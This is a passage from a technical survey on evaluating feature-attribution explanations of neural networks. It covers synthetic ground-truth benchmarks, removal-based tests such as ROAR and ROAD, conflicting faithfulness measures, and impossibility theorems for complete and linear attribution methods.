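For orange, with the values (255, 127, 0), an exact match gives $1 + 1 + 1 - 2 = 1$. If one value is wrong, the result is $1 + 1 + 0 - 2 = 0$. Further layers add up the results for each colour over the whole image, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

Each pixel of the winning colour counts equally in favour of the answer, each pixel of another patch colour counts against it, and background pixels have no effect. Zhang and colleagues compared attributions with this ground truth using precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully the attribution covers those pixels). The F1 score combines the two, and a method needed at least 0.5 to pass:

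| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | passed when signs were ignored, failed on positive or negative pixels alone |
| LIME | passed or failed depending on how it divided the image into regions |
| Integrated Gradients | passed with the true background as baseline, failed with black |
| Occlusion | passed with the true background as baseline, failed with black |
| Grad-CAM, IBA and ExPerturb | passed on positive pixels, against a smoothed ground truth |

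DeepSHAP combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. IBA limits the information passing through a hidden layer to find which information the prediction depends on, and ExPerturb searches for a mask over the input.

Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline because black was the wrong baseline for finding the pixels that the network counts. The background value, (20, 20, 20), looks almost the same as black, but the researchers had added channels that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the design, including black. Changing the background from black to dark grey therefore changes the output, so Integrated Gradients correctly gives background pixels a score relative to black.

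The extra channels imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues used them to check tests that alter pixels and measure the change in output, without a known answer. Insertion adds the highest-ranked pixels to a black image, deletion replaces them with black, and Sensitivity-N changes a random set of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of their scores. The researchers reported how well each test's ranking of eight methods correlated with the ranking from the ground truth:

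| Test | With unpredictable responses | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Zhang and colleagues' rankings of the eight methods give correlations of −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02, which do not match the first column. On either set of figures, insertion was useless for ranking the methods once the network responded erratically to black pixels.

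### Removing a bird's beak

When researchers set a network's weights by hand, they know for certain which features it relies on, but nobody would use such a network. They can instead find out what a trained network relies on by intervening on its inputs, provided that the edited inputs resemble its training data.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) makes it possible to test an explanation against a known answer, using computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, out of 2,592 possible. The software can redraw the same scene without the beak, for example, and fill in whatever was behind it. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so such a picture is not out of distribution. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training label divides the probability equally among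 them.

The importance of a part $S_j$ is the fall in the score for the correct species when the part disappears:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

If a network gives a bird a score of 8 with all its parts, 3 without the beak and 7.5 without the feet, the importance of each part is the drop in score when it is removed, which is 5 for the beak and 0.5 for the feet. Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution inside each part and measure how well these sums correlate with the importances. The importances are a ground truth about the trained network, regardless of what the designers expected it to learn.

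The other measures check whether the parts an explanation marks as important are enough to preserve the prediction, whether removing those parts changes the prediction, and whether explanations for different species highlight different parts. The measures also include how often removing a background object leaves the score almost unchanged. Without this check, an explanation that highlights everything could look good if the network responded to the whole picture.

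Removing one part at a time can miss parts that the network uses. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the network to recognise a bird, removing only one of them changes nothing, just as changing only Alice's gender or only her credit did not alter the decision on her loan. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their scores assume a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do.

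One of their measures also uses the designed rule. It lists every set of parts that is enough to identify the species, finds the set that best matches the explanation, and scores the overlap. Suppose the beak and tail together are enough, and so are the wings and eyes. If the network uses the beak and tail but the explanation names the wings and eyes, this measure gives the wrong explanation a perfect score. Comparing the explanation with the importances measured by removing parts would reveal the error.

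### The same idea for shapes, curves and tables

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extended FunnyBirds to other kinds of data in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then converted each silhouette's outline into a time series by recording its distance from a central point. For tabular data, they trained a network on three numerical features. They distinguished features that determine the correct label from features that influence the model, and used the latter as ground truth.

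Their similarity score adds up the overlap between the attribution and the true importances, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

No method did well everywhere. For the silhouettes, the three gradient-based methods had nearly equal scores, but on a different measure LIME scored highest, at 0.932, and the plain gradient scored 0.500, the same as chance. That measure tests whether a map ranks relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones. LIME divides the picture into regions, so it separates the bird from its background even when it marks the wrong part of the bird as important.

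The plain gradient scores almost perfectly in the table largely because of how the benchmark defines importance. Each feature takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a feature's importance is the change in the output when it drops by one step. This change is almost exactly the slope times 0.01. For $f = x^2$ at $x = 0.5$, the output drops by $0.25 - 0.2401 = 0.0099$, while the slope of 1 times 0.01 is 0.01.

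Integrated Gradients describes the change from a baseline of zero, which is not the change this benchmark measures. On the curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the benchmark would give $x$ an importance of zero well inside the flat part, so it would count the gradient as right and Integrated Gradients as wrong. A benchmark's known answer therefore holds only for a particular size of change, and the choice of that size can favour one method.

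### Editing restaurant reviews

Software can't yet cleanly change a single aspect of a restaurant review, so for *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to do it. The editors rewrote real reviews as if one aspect of the meal (the food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The project produced 15,089 texts from 2,299 original reviews. Five other people checked each edit, and five rated each text from one to five stars.

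The explanations in this benchmark predict how much a concept, such as good food, affects a model's star rating. For a review $x$ and its edited version $x'$, the true effect is the change in the model's output, $f(x') - f(x)$. If $e(x, c')$ is the effect that the explanation predicts for changing the concept to $c'$, its error over a set $D$ of pairs is

$$\mathrm{Error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x') \in D} \mathrm{Dist}\big(f(x') - f(x),\ e(x, c')\big)$$

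where Dist measures the distance between the two effects. If an edit lowers the model's probability of five stars from 0.7 to 0.2, the true effect is −0.5, and an explanation that predicts −0.3 is off by 0.2.

Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods, including TCAV and a version of SHAP for concepts, with a simple matching baseline. To estimate how bad food would change the model's output for the lobster review, the baseline looks for another real review with bad food, good decor and rude service, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. A separate classifier supplies the labels for matching, so the baseline needs neither the edited text nor access to the model's internals.

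Most of the six methods could not beat a simple matching baseline. This is not very surprising, because matching uses the model's real outputs on ordinary text and so comes close to being an intervention itself. Some of the other methods were also used for a task they were not designed for. Abraham and colleagues had to adapt TCAV, for instance, because it measures sensitivity to a concept rather than the effect of replacing "excellent" with "terrible". The results largely agreed across three definitions of distance, which give different weight to the direction and size of an effect.

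The edits show how the model responds to a change in a concept, but not which words caused the response. An editor who removes all mention of the food also shortens the review, and the model may respond to the change in length. This limitation matters little for an explanation in terms of concepts, but testing scores for individual words would need finer edits.

### Can a question have a unique explanation?

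*GridVQA-X*, a benchmark by Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), tests explanations of models that combine images and text. Each example is a grid of coloured shapes with a question such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The red squares to the left are the targets, the blue circle is the anchor, and everything else is a distractor. The paper argues that the targets and anchor are the only correct explanation because changing a distractor can't change the answer. It calls any explanation that gives credit to a distractor "verifiably unfaithful".

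As stated, the proof fails even for the question, because changing a green triangle to the left of the circle into a red square raises the count by one. The claim is true only of changes that do not create a new target, such as removing a distractor or moving it to another irrelevant position. Zhou and colleagues treat absence more carefully, since their region includes places where a watermark could have appeared but did not.

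A corrected proof would still concern only the question's logic. AttributionLab objects that a trained model may reach the right answer in another way. For example, it could count all the red squares and subtract those on the right. Removing a red square on the right would then change both the total and the number subtracted, so the answer would stay the same even though the model used that square in its calculation. A model could also ignore position if the training images allowed it.

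Belsare and colleagues address this possibility with two models that have the same architecture but different training data. In one dataset, red squares appear only in the correct area, so a model can count them without checking where they are. In the other, the software also places red squares in the wrong area, so this shortcut usually fails.

The model trained with the shortcut available scored 100% on the kind of image it was trained on but only 49% on the other kind. On sparse grids, it scored 100% on questions that only asked whether a certain kind of object was present or how many there were, but 8% on counting questions with two anchors, identified by both colour and shape. The model trained without the shortcut got nearly every question right.

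These results are much better evidence than the proof, because they show how the models behave when the designed rule and the shortcut give different answers. They show that one model does not use position properly, but not that the other follows the designed rule step by step, since the researchers could only rule out the shortcuts they had thought of. If the first model's wrong answers equal the total number of red squares, that would confirm that it counts them all.

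An explanation method should give clearly different results for the two models. The gradient-based MultiViz put about 44% of its attribution on the targets and anchors for both models. MultiSHAP, which uses Shapley values to measure interactions between words and parts of the image, put 69% on them for the shortcut model and 62% for the other. MultiSHAP highlighted every object with the target's colour and shape, including those in the wrong place.

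For the shortcut model, highlighting all the red squares would be correct. For the other model, Belsare and colleagues count it as an error, but whether it is one depends on how the model handles the extra squares. Removing an extra square and measuring the change in the model's scores would show whether that square has an effect.

They also tested methods that give a single number for how much a model combines image and text. They required this number to rise as a question mentioned more anchors, but on one kind of counting question, EMAP's estimate fell from 0.82 with one anchor to 0.67 with three. This requirement again assumes that a harder question must make the model compute in a particular way.

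### Do the rankings carry over to ordinary models?

The rankings do not carry over well even from one artificial setting to another. Grad-CAM came close to the top in Yang and Kim's test with pasted objects, but last of eight in Zhang and colleagues' ranking for the network that counts coloured pixels. Much of the difference comes from the images. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map, which can cover a large, solid object such as a pasted dog but can't separate the coloured pixels in a patch from the background pixels, which are scattered at random and make up about half of the patch.

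Zhang and colleagues built another network that counts white pixels and returns the remainder after dividing by 30. LRP, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients found the white pixels almost perfectly. IBA, which came second on the coloured patches, was the worst method here, beating only random and constant maps. The researchers set the weights of both networks by hand and used similar images, so changing the task was enough to reorder the methods.

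Yang and Kim concede that success on their images does not guarantee correct attributions for real ones, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This argument is reasonable when we know why the method failed and the same cause is present in the real model. Guided Backpropagation, for example, also responded weakly to what a network had learned when it was tested on ordinary photographs, so its failure is likely to recur.

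Artificial tests can also be harder than real ones. The hand-set colour detector's output drops from 1 to 0 when one colour value changes by a single level out of 255, whereas a trained network would normally treat two such similar shades almost alike. A method that relies on slopes could therefore do poorly on the artificial network for reasons that don't apply to the trained one. Zhang and colleagues show that several methods produce similar-looking maps for a network trained on photographs, but that network has no known answer, so the resemblance can't confirm that the same errors occur.

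Zhou and colleagues suggest that before explaining a real model, developers should train similar models that must use a planted feature, and check that their chosen method finds it. A hospital worried about watermarks on its X-rays could randomise the labels, add watermarks to one class, train its usual network and check whether the attribution maps highlight them. This keeps the architecture and type of image the same, but the result would still apply mainly to watermarks. As networks learned to use a planted watermark, SHAP gave it a steadily larger share of the attribution, but for other artefacts the trend was weak or erratic. SHAP was also worse at finding watermarks in small type, which developers would be most likely to overlook.

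## Why do tests that remove features rank methods differently?

Most trained models have no planted watermark or hand-set weights, so there is no known answer to compare an explanation with. Researchers usually test explanations of these models by removing features and measuring how the output changes. If an explanation is right, removing the features it ranks highest should change the output substantially.

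### Five measures and a small example

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicts. The deletion curves used in earlier experiments track this score as we remove features, starting with the highest-ranked. The insertion curves track it as we add features to an empty input in the same order. A ranking is better if the average score is lower for deletion or higher for insertion.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a set $R$ of selected features, such as the top-ranked ones. If $x^R$ keeps only those features and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps only the others, then

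$$\mathrm{Suff}(R) = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \mathrm{Comp}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected features alone nearly preserve the model's output. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when those features are removed, so a high score is good. Infidelity, introduced by Yeh and colleagues, is the average squared error in an attribution's predictions of how chosen changes to the input affect the output.

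Suppose a model computes $s = 0.6\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4x_3$, all three features are 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. One explanation ranks the features in the order 1, 3, 2 and another in the order 3, 1, 2. Taking the top feature of each as $R$ gives:

| Ranking | Deletion (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Insertion (high) | Sufficiency (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
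| 3, 1, 2 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The ranking that starts with $x_3$ does better on deletion and comprehensiveness, while the one that starts with $x_1$ does better on insertion and sufficiency. Both results are correct and involve no measurement error. Removing $x_1$ has no effect because $x_2$ replaces it, but $x_1$ alone preserves more of the output than $x_3$ alone.

Infidelity depends on which changes we choose. If we remove one feature at a time, the effects are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the attribution (0, 0, 0.4) has an infidelity of zero. But this attribution implies that removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together has no effect, when doing so lowers the output by 0.6.

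### When the output falls because the input is strange

In the example, 0 clearly means that a feature is absent. A photograph has no such value, since a grey or black pixel is still a pixel. A picture full of such pixels is out of distribution, and this alone may lower the model's output. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, this effect made insertion useless for ranking methods.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs fell from 76.7% on unaltered photographs to 0.5% on altered ones. A new network trained on altered photographs reached 63.5% on altered ones. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed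 to recognise the objects, but the original network could not use it.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The more the new network's accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores.

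On three sets of photographs, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and often did worse. Squaring the scores, which moves pixels with strongly negative scores to the top of the ranking, made these methods slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps from noisy copies of an image before averaging them, did far better, as did VarGrad, which takes the variance of those maps.

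ROAR's retraining removes the mismatch between training and test images, but ROAR then no longer tests the model that the attribution explains. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR's result as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

In an artificial example from Hooker and colleagues, each input has 16 features. All of them contain the same random noise in different amounts, but only four also contain a signal that determines the label. The researchers tested a ranking that put the 12 features without the signal first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They took this as proof that retraining had exposed a bad ranking.

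But the original model may well have relied on those 12 features. If $x_1$ is signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the same noise, the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal by subtracting the noise. It relies on $x_2$, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about the label. A linear model fitted to all 16 features would generally use the other 12 in this way. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features, because they contain it in different amounts. The ranking therefore describes the data poorly, but the quick fall without retraining reflects the original model's reliance on the 12 features.

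Duplicated features cause a related problem. If a model computes $2x_1$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, we can remove either feature and retrain without losing accuracy. ROAR therefore gives the gradient (2, 0) and the swapped map (0, 2) the same score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide a good ranking. They recommend removing features in several stages, since accuracy should drop sharply when the last copy is gone.

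### Information in the shape of the mask

ROAR can also fail because the removed pixels leave a visible outline. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. With a good attribution map, ROAR removes the object's pixels, but the retrained network can still tell which side the object was on from where the pixels are missing. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

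In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that this happens with real images. They trained a network on masks alone, which marked where pixels had been removed but contained none of the picture. It classified CIFAR-10 images with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They describe the leak using mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the altered image $x'$, the class $C$ and the mask $M$,

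$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to recover from the altered image, but is zero if the altered image shows exactly which pixels are missing.

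Rong and colleagues therefore made the missing pixels harder to detect. They replaced each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for those beside, above and below it and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, and added a little noise. They then ranked eight attribution methods in different ways and calculated the rank correlations between the results:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
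|---|---|---|
| Removing most or least relevant pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made little difference, the resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), skips it and evaluates the original network. This takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time. However, agreement between two rankings doesn't show that either is right, since both may favour the same kind of map.

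One such preference is for maps whose high scores form compact blobs, because averaging neighbouring pixels can nearly restore an isolated pixel but not the middle of a large hole. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already suggested that smooth maps do better in ROAR, and found that its own method matched Grad-CAM's results when its maps were smoothed.

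In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023), blurring the attribution maps improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, though many of the differences were small. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about what the model relies on.

Blurring might still improve a map by averaging out noise, so these results alone don't prove that the tests are biased. Another of their experiments is more convincing because it uses no attributions. After they removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% after they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither mask contains any information about a model, yet ROAR would score the rectangle much higher. This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad,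 which tend to remove whole objects where other methods remove scattered pixels.

Song and colleagues also construct a case in which a constant map scores better than an informative one. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1, and the label equals $x_1$. An attribution points to $x_1$ for half of the models and to $x_2$ for the rest. If we set the chosen feature to 0 and retrain on the combined data, the best possible accuracy is 75%. A map that points to $x_1$ for every model reduces it to 50% and so gets a better score.

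### Do large gradients mark informative pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to compare the top and bottom of a ranking. Let $P(S)$ be the accuracy of a network trained and tested on images that show only the pixels in $S$. For the $k$ highest-ranked and $k$ lowest-ranked pixels, their measure is

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = P(\text{top } k) - P(\text{bottom } k)$$

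A random ranking scores 0 on average. The gradients of ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet scored below 0 when $k$ was below 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. The score was positive for networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause wrong predictions.

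Because DiffROAR also relies on retrained networks, Shah and colleagues created images in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image contained a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless pattern, one above the other in random order. Networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, but the gradients of ordinary networks still highlighted both halves. When the digit was always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of both halves "feature leakage", because the gradients for one image highlight places where the digit appears in others.

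Their simplified version of the task suggests that these gradients may still be faithful. Each input has ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is 1 or −1 and gives the label. The sum of the first five numbers therefore always equals the label. The gradient of this sum is 1 for each of the five, which is correct because raising any of them would raise the output equally. Gradient times input is nonzero only for the number that contains the label. The gradient describes how the output would change if the input changed, so it is a poor guide to which part of this input produced the output.

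### Training on masked inputs

Another solution to the out-of-distribution problem is to train the model on inputs with missing features before explaining it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) calls this Counterfactual Training. ROAR trains new networks for every attribution method and every amount of removal, whereas Counterfactual Training needs only one model, which is also the model tested. This training is meant to limit how much explanations depend on what the model would predict regardless of the evidence, but it isn't guaranteed to eliminate this influence or that of the random seed.

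In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build such masking into the training of a language model, Steerling-8B. During training, a mask symbol replaces a random share of the words, from none to all, and the model learns to restore the originals. The symbol therefore becomes a familiar sign that a word is missing. To measure a word's importance, the researchers replace it with this symbol and record the change in the output's logit.

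Hiding features during training makes the measurement more trustworthy, but only for models trained this way. It can also change what the model relies on. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and training often hides one of them, the model has to learn to use either. Removing one may then have little effect, while removing both has a large effect. The same kind of redundancy made sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree in the first example.

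### An early study of reliability

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, asked whether removal tests give consistent results. They tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on one network trained on CIFAR-10. Their measures included the average fall in the output as they removed up to 100 pixels, and the correlation between each pixel's score and the effect of changing that pixel alone.

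Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the least relevant were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input came last. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing such areas with the average colour loses little information. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour also changed some rankings.

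The rankings also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in performance, since a method can work better on some images than on others.

The different measures also agreed only weakly. Images on which SHAP did well in one removal order tended to be those on which it did badly in the other. The average falls in the two orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images, but a large fall is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are removed first. A likely reason for the pattern is that the network's confidence falls easily on some images, whichever pixels change. Tomsett and colleagues present their results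 as an illustration from a single network and advise others to repeat the checks on their own models.

### Which claim does the explanation make?

Inconsistent results might suggest that researchers need a more accurate test. Shanklin and colleagues argue that accuracy is not the main problem, because the measures can conflict even when every calculation is exact. In their example, a model scores 20 when all four features are present. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The model scores 1 with only features 1 and 2, 7 with 2 and 3, 6 with 3 and 4, and 5 with 1 and 4. They compare three attributions, using the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

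| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure, and any two measures rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of scores doesn't specify which claim. The claim could be that the top features are enough to preserve the output, that the output falls without them, or that the scores predict the effects of particular changes. They argue that the explanation's purpose must determine which claim to test.

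They apply this to the notices US lenders send to explain why they refused credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the credit use figure is wrong, the applicant has no reason from the notice to check it.

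Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone isn't always better. In Alice's case, either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, so fixing only one leaves the penalty in place and neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notices supports comparing applicants with someone close to the approval threshold, but doesn't settle how a measure should treat joint effects.

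Madsen and colleagues give a more definite standard. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. It must meet two conditions. Its scores must predict the effect of each intervention to within $\xi$, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted one, the first condition is

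$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

By this standard, the scores (12, 3, 2, 1) are perfectly faithful for removing single features from the four-feature model, provided that training included inputs with one feature removed. They are far from faithful for removing pairs. Adding the scores for features 3 and 4 predicts that removing both lowers the output by 3, but the output actually falls by $20 - 1 = 19$, so the tolerance would have to be at least 16.

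The definition treats an attribution as a prediction of effects, which settles a question that Shanklin and colleagues leave open. It also rules out tests on inputs that the model was never prepared for. But it doesn't specify which interventions to include, and a narrow set can make the standard easy to meet. For example, Steerling-8B's word scores are the measured effects of masking single words, so they predict those effects perfectly by construction, but they may not correctly predict the effect of masking two words together.

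A lender could combine the two proposals by first using the purpose of the notice to decide which changes to an application matter, such as correcting one entry or two related ones. The lender would then have to check that the model's training data included applications like the altered ones before using the model's responses to them to judge the explanation.

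## What can a user conclude from an attribution?

People refused a loan usually want to know whether changing one entry in the application, such as income, would change the decision. A doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both questions ask how a model responds when a feature changes, and people often answer them from the sign or size of an attribution score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results. They prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses, even if the attribution contains no errors.

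### Completeness and linearity

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Complete scores, as before, add up to the change in output from the baseline, but Bilodeau and colleagues allow the baseline to be a whole distribution $\mu$, such as the training data:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

This version of linearity applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. It requires feature $j$ to get the same score as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model.

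Integrated Gradients has both properties for functions that are smooth enough, and so does SHAP when it fills in unknown features independently of the known ones. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not have both.

### Two functions with the same score

If a model has only one feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(x) - f(x')$. Take the input 1, the baseline 0 and two functions:

$$f_{\text{up}}(x) = x, \qquad f_{\text{down}}(x) = \min(3x,\ 2 - x)$$

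The second function rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives $x$ a score of 1. But raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.9. A user therefore can't conclude from the positive score that raising $x$ would raise the output.

The score is correct for both functions, because going from 0 to 1 raises each output by 1. But the user's question is about inputs close to 1, and the score doesn't show how the output changes there. Both functions are simple, and a network with a single ReLU can compute the second one as $3x - \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 2)$.

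We can also change the score without changing the behaviour near $x = 1$. Adding $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$ to $f_{\text{up}}$ has no effect above 0.5, but it raises the output at the baseline to $c/2$, so the score becomes $1 - c/2$. The score is 0 with $c = 2$ and −1 with $c = 4$, although raising $x$ from 1 raises the output either way. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature has no effect.

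Bilodeau and colleagues use the same construction for models with many features. They build the function they need for one feature and add it to functions of the others. Linearity then ensures that the other features don't affect the first feature's score.

To state the result, suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the model follows behaviour $g_0$ or $g_1$ near $x$. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that follow $g_0$, and sensitivity is the lowest among all models that follow $g_1$. The theorem is that

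$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

In the example, both functions have a score of 1, so the user answers "falling" with the same probability $p$ for each. The answer is right with probability $p$ for $f_{\text{down}}$ and $1 - p$ for $f_{\text{up}}$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user tossed a coin.

### How often the inference fails

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes ones that combine either behaviour near $x$ with straight-line pieces farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and for them the score does reveal the slope.

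The theorem is also a worst-case result, proving that misleading pairs of networks exist but not that training often produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages over models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For example, with $n = 2$ and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the score at $x = 1$ is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs for about 31% of the models.

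They prove that the signs disagree for at least a quarter of the models whenever the average of $X^n$ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. The proof also assumes that the baseline averages zero. The proposition omits this condition, and the claim can fail without it. For example, with a single baseline of 0.9 and $n = 2$, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time, because the score then describes a short step that ends at the input.

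Their experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attribution predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output would vary by an unusually large amount. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was demanding because it assessed single pixels, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map.

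### Asking the model directly

A single query at $x = 1.1$ distinguishes $f_{\text{up}}$ from $f_{\text{down}}$. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and, if no reliable method exists for answering it, running the model on changed inputs.

We can guarantee an answer only if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose it can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to detect any effect of at least 0.01 when the feature moves by up to 0.05. An effect that large takes at least a fifth of that range to build up, so a random query has at least a 20% chance of landing where the output has changed. Eleven random queries then detect the effect with a probability of at least 91%. If the feature has no effect, we won't detect one.

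The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, with the same sizes of change and effect, the paper estimates that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 evaluations. Testing every combination of pixels in an image is infeasible, so users still need a way to choose which features to query.

### When an explanation adds information

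Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the question to methods that are not complete and linear. They start with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model could be. An explanation is informative if it makes the set of remaining candidates less complex than the prediction alone does. They measure complexity by how well the candidates can fit random labels $\sigma_i$, each 1 or −1, at $n$ random inputs:

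$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)}{n}\Big]$$

If the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, its gradient at one input is not informative, because we can give a function any slope at that input without changing it outside a tiny neighbourhood. SHAP is likewise uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Gradients become informative if the slopes are limited and change gradually, and SHAP becomes informative if the trees have limited depth.

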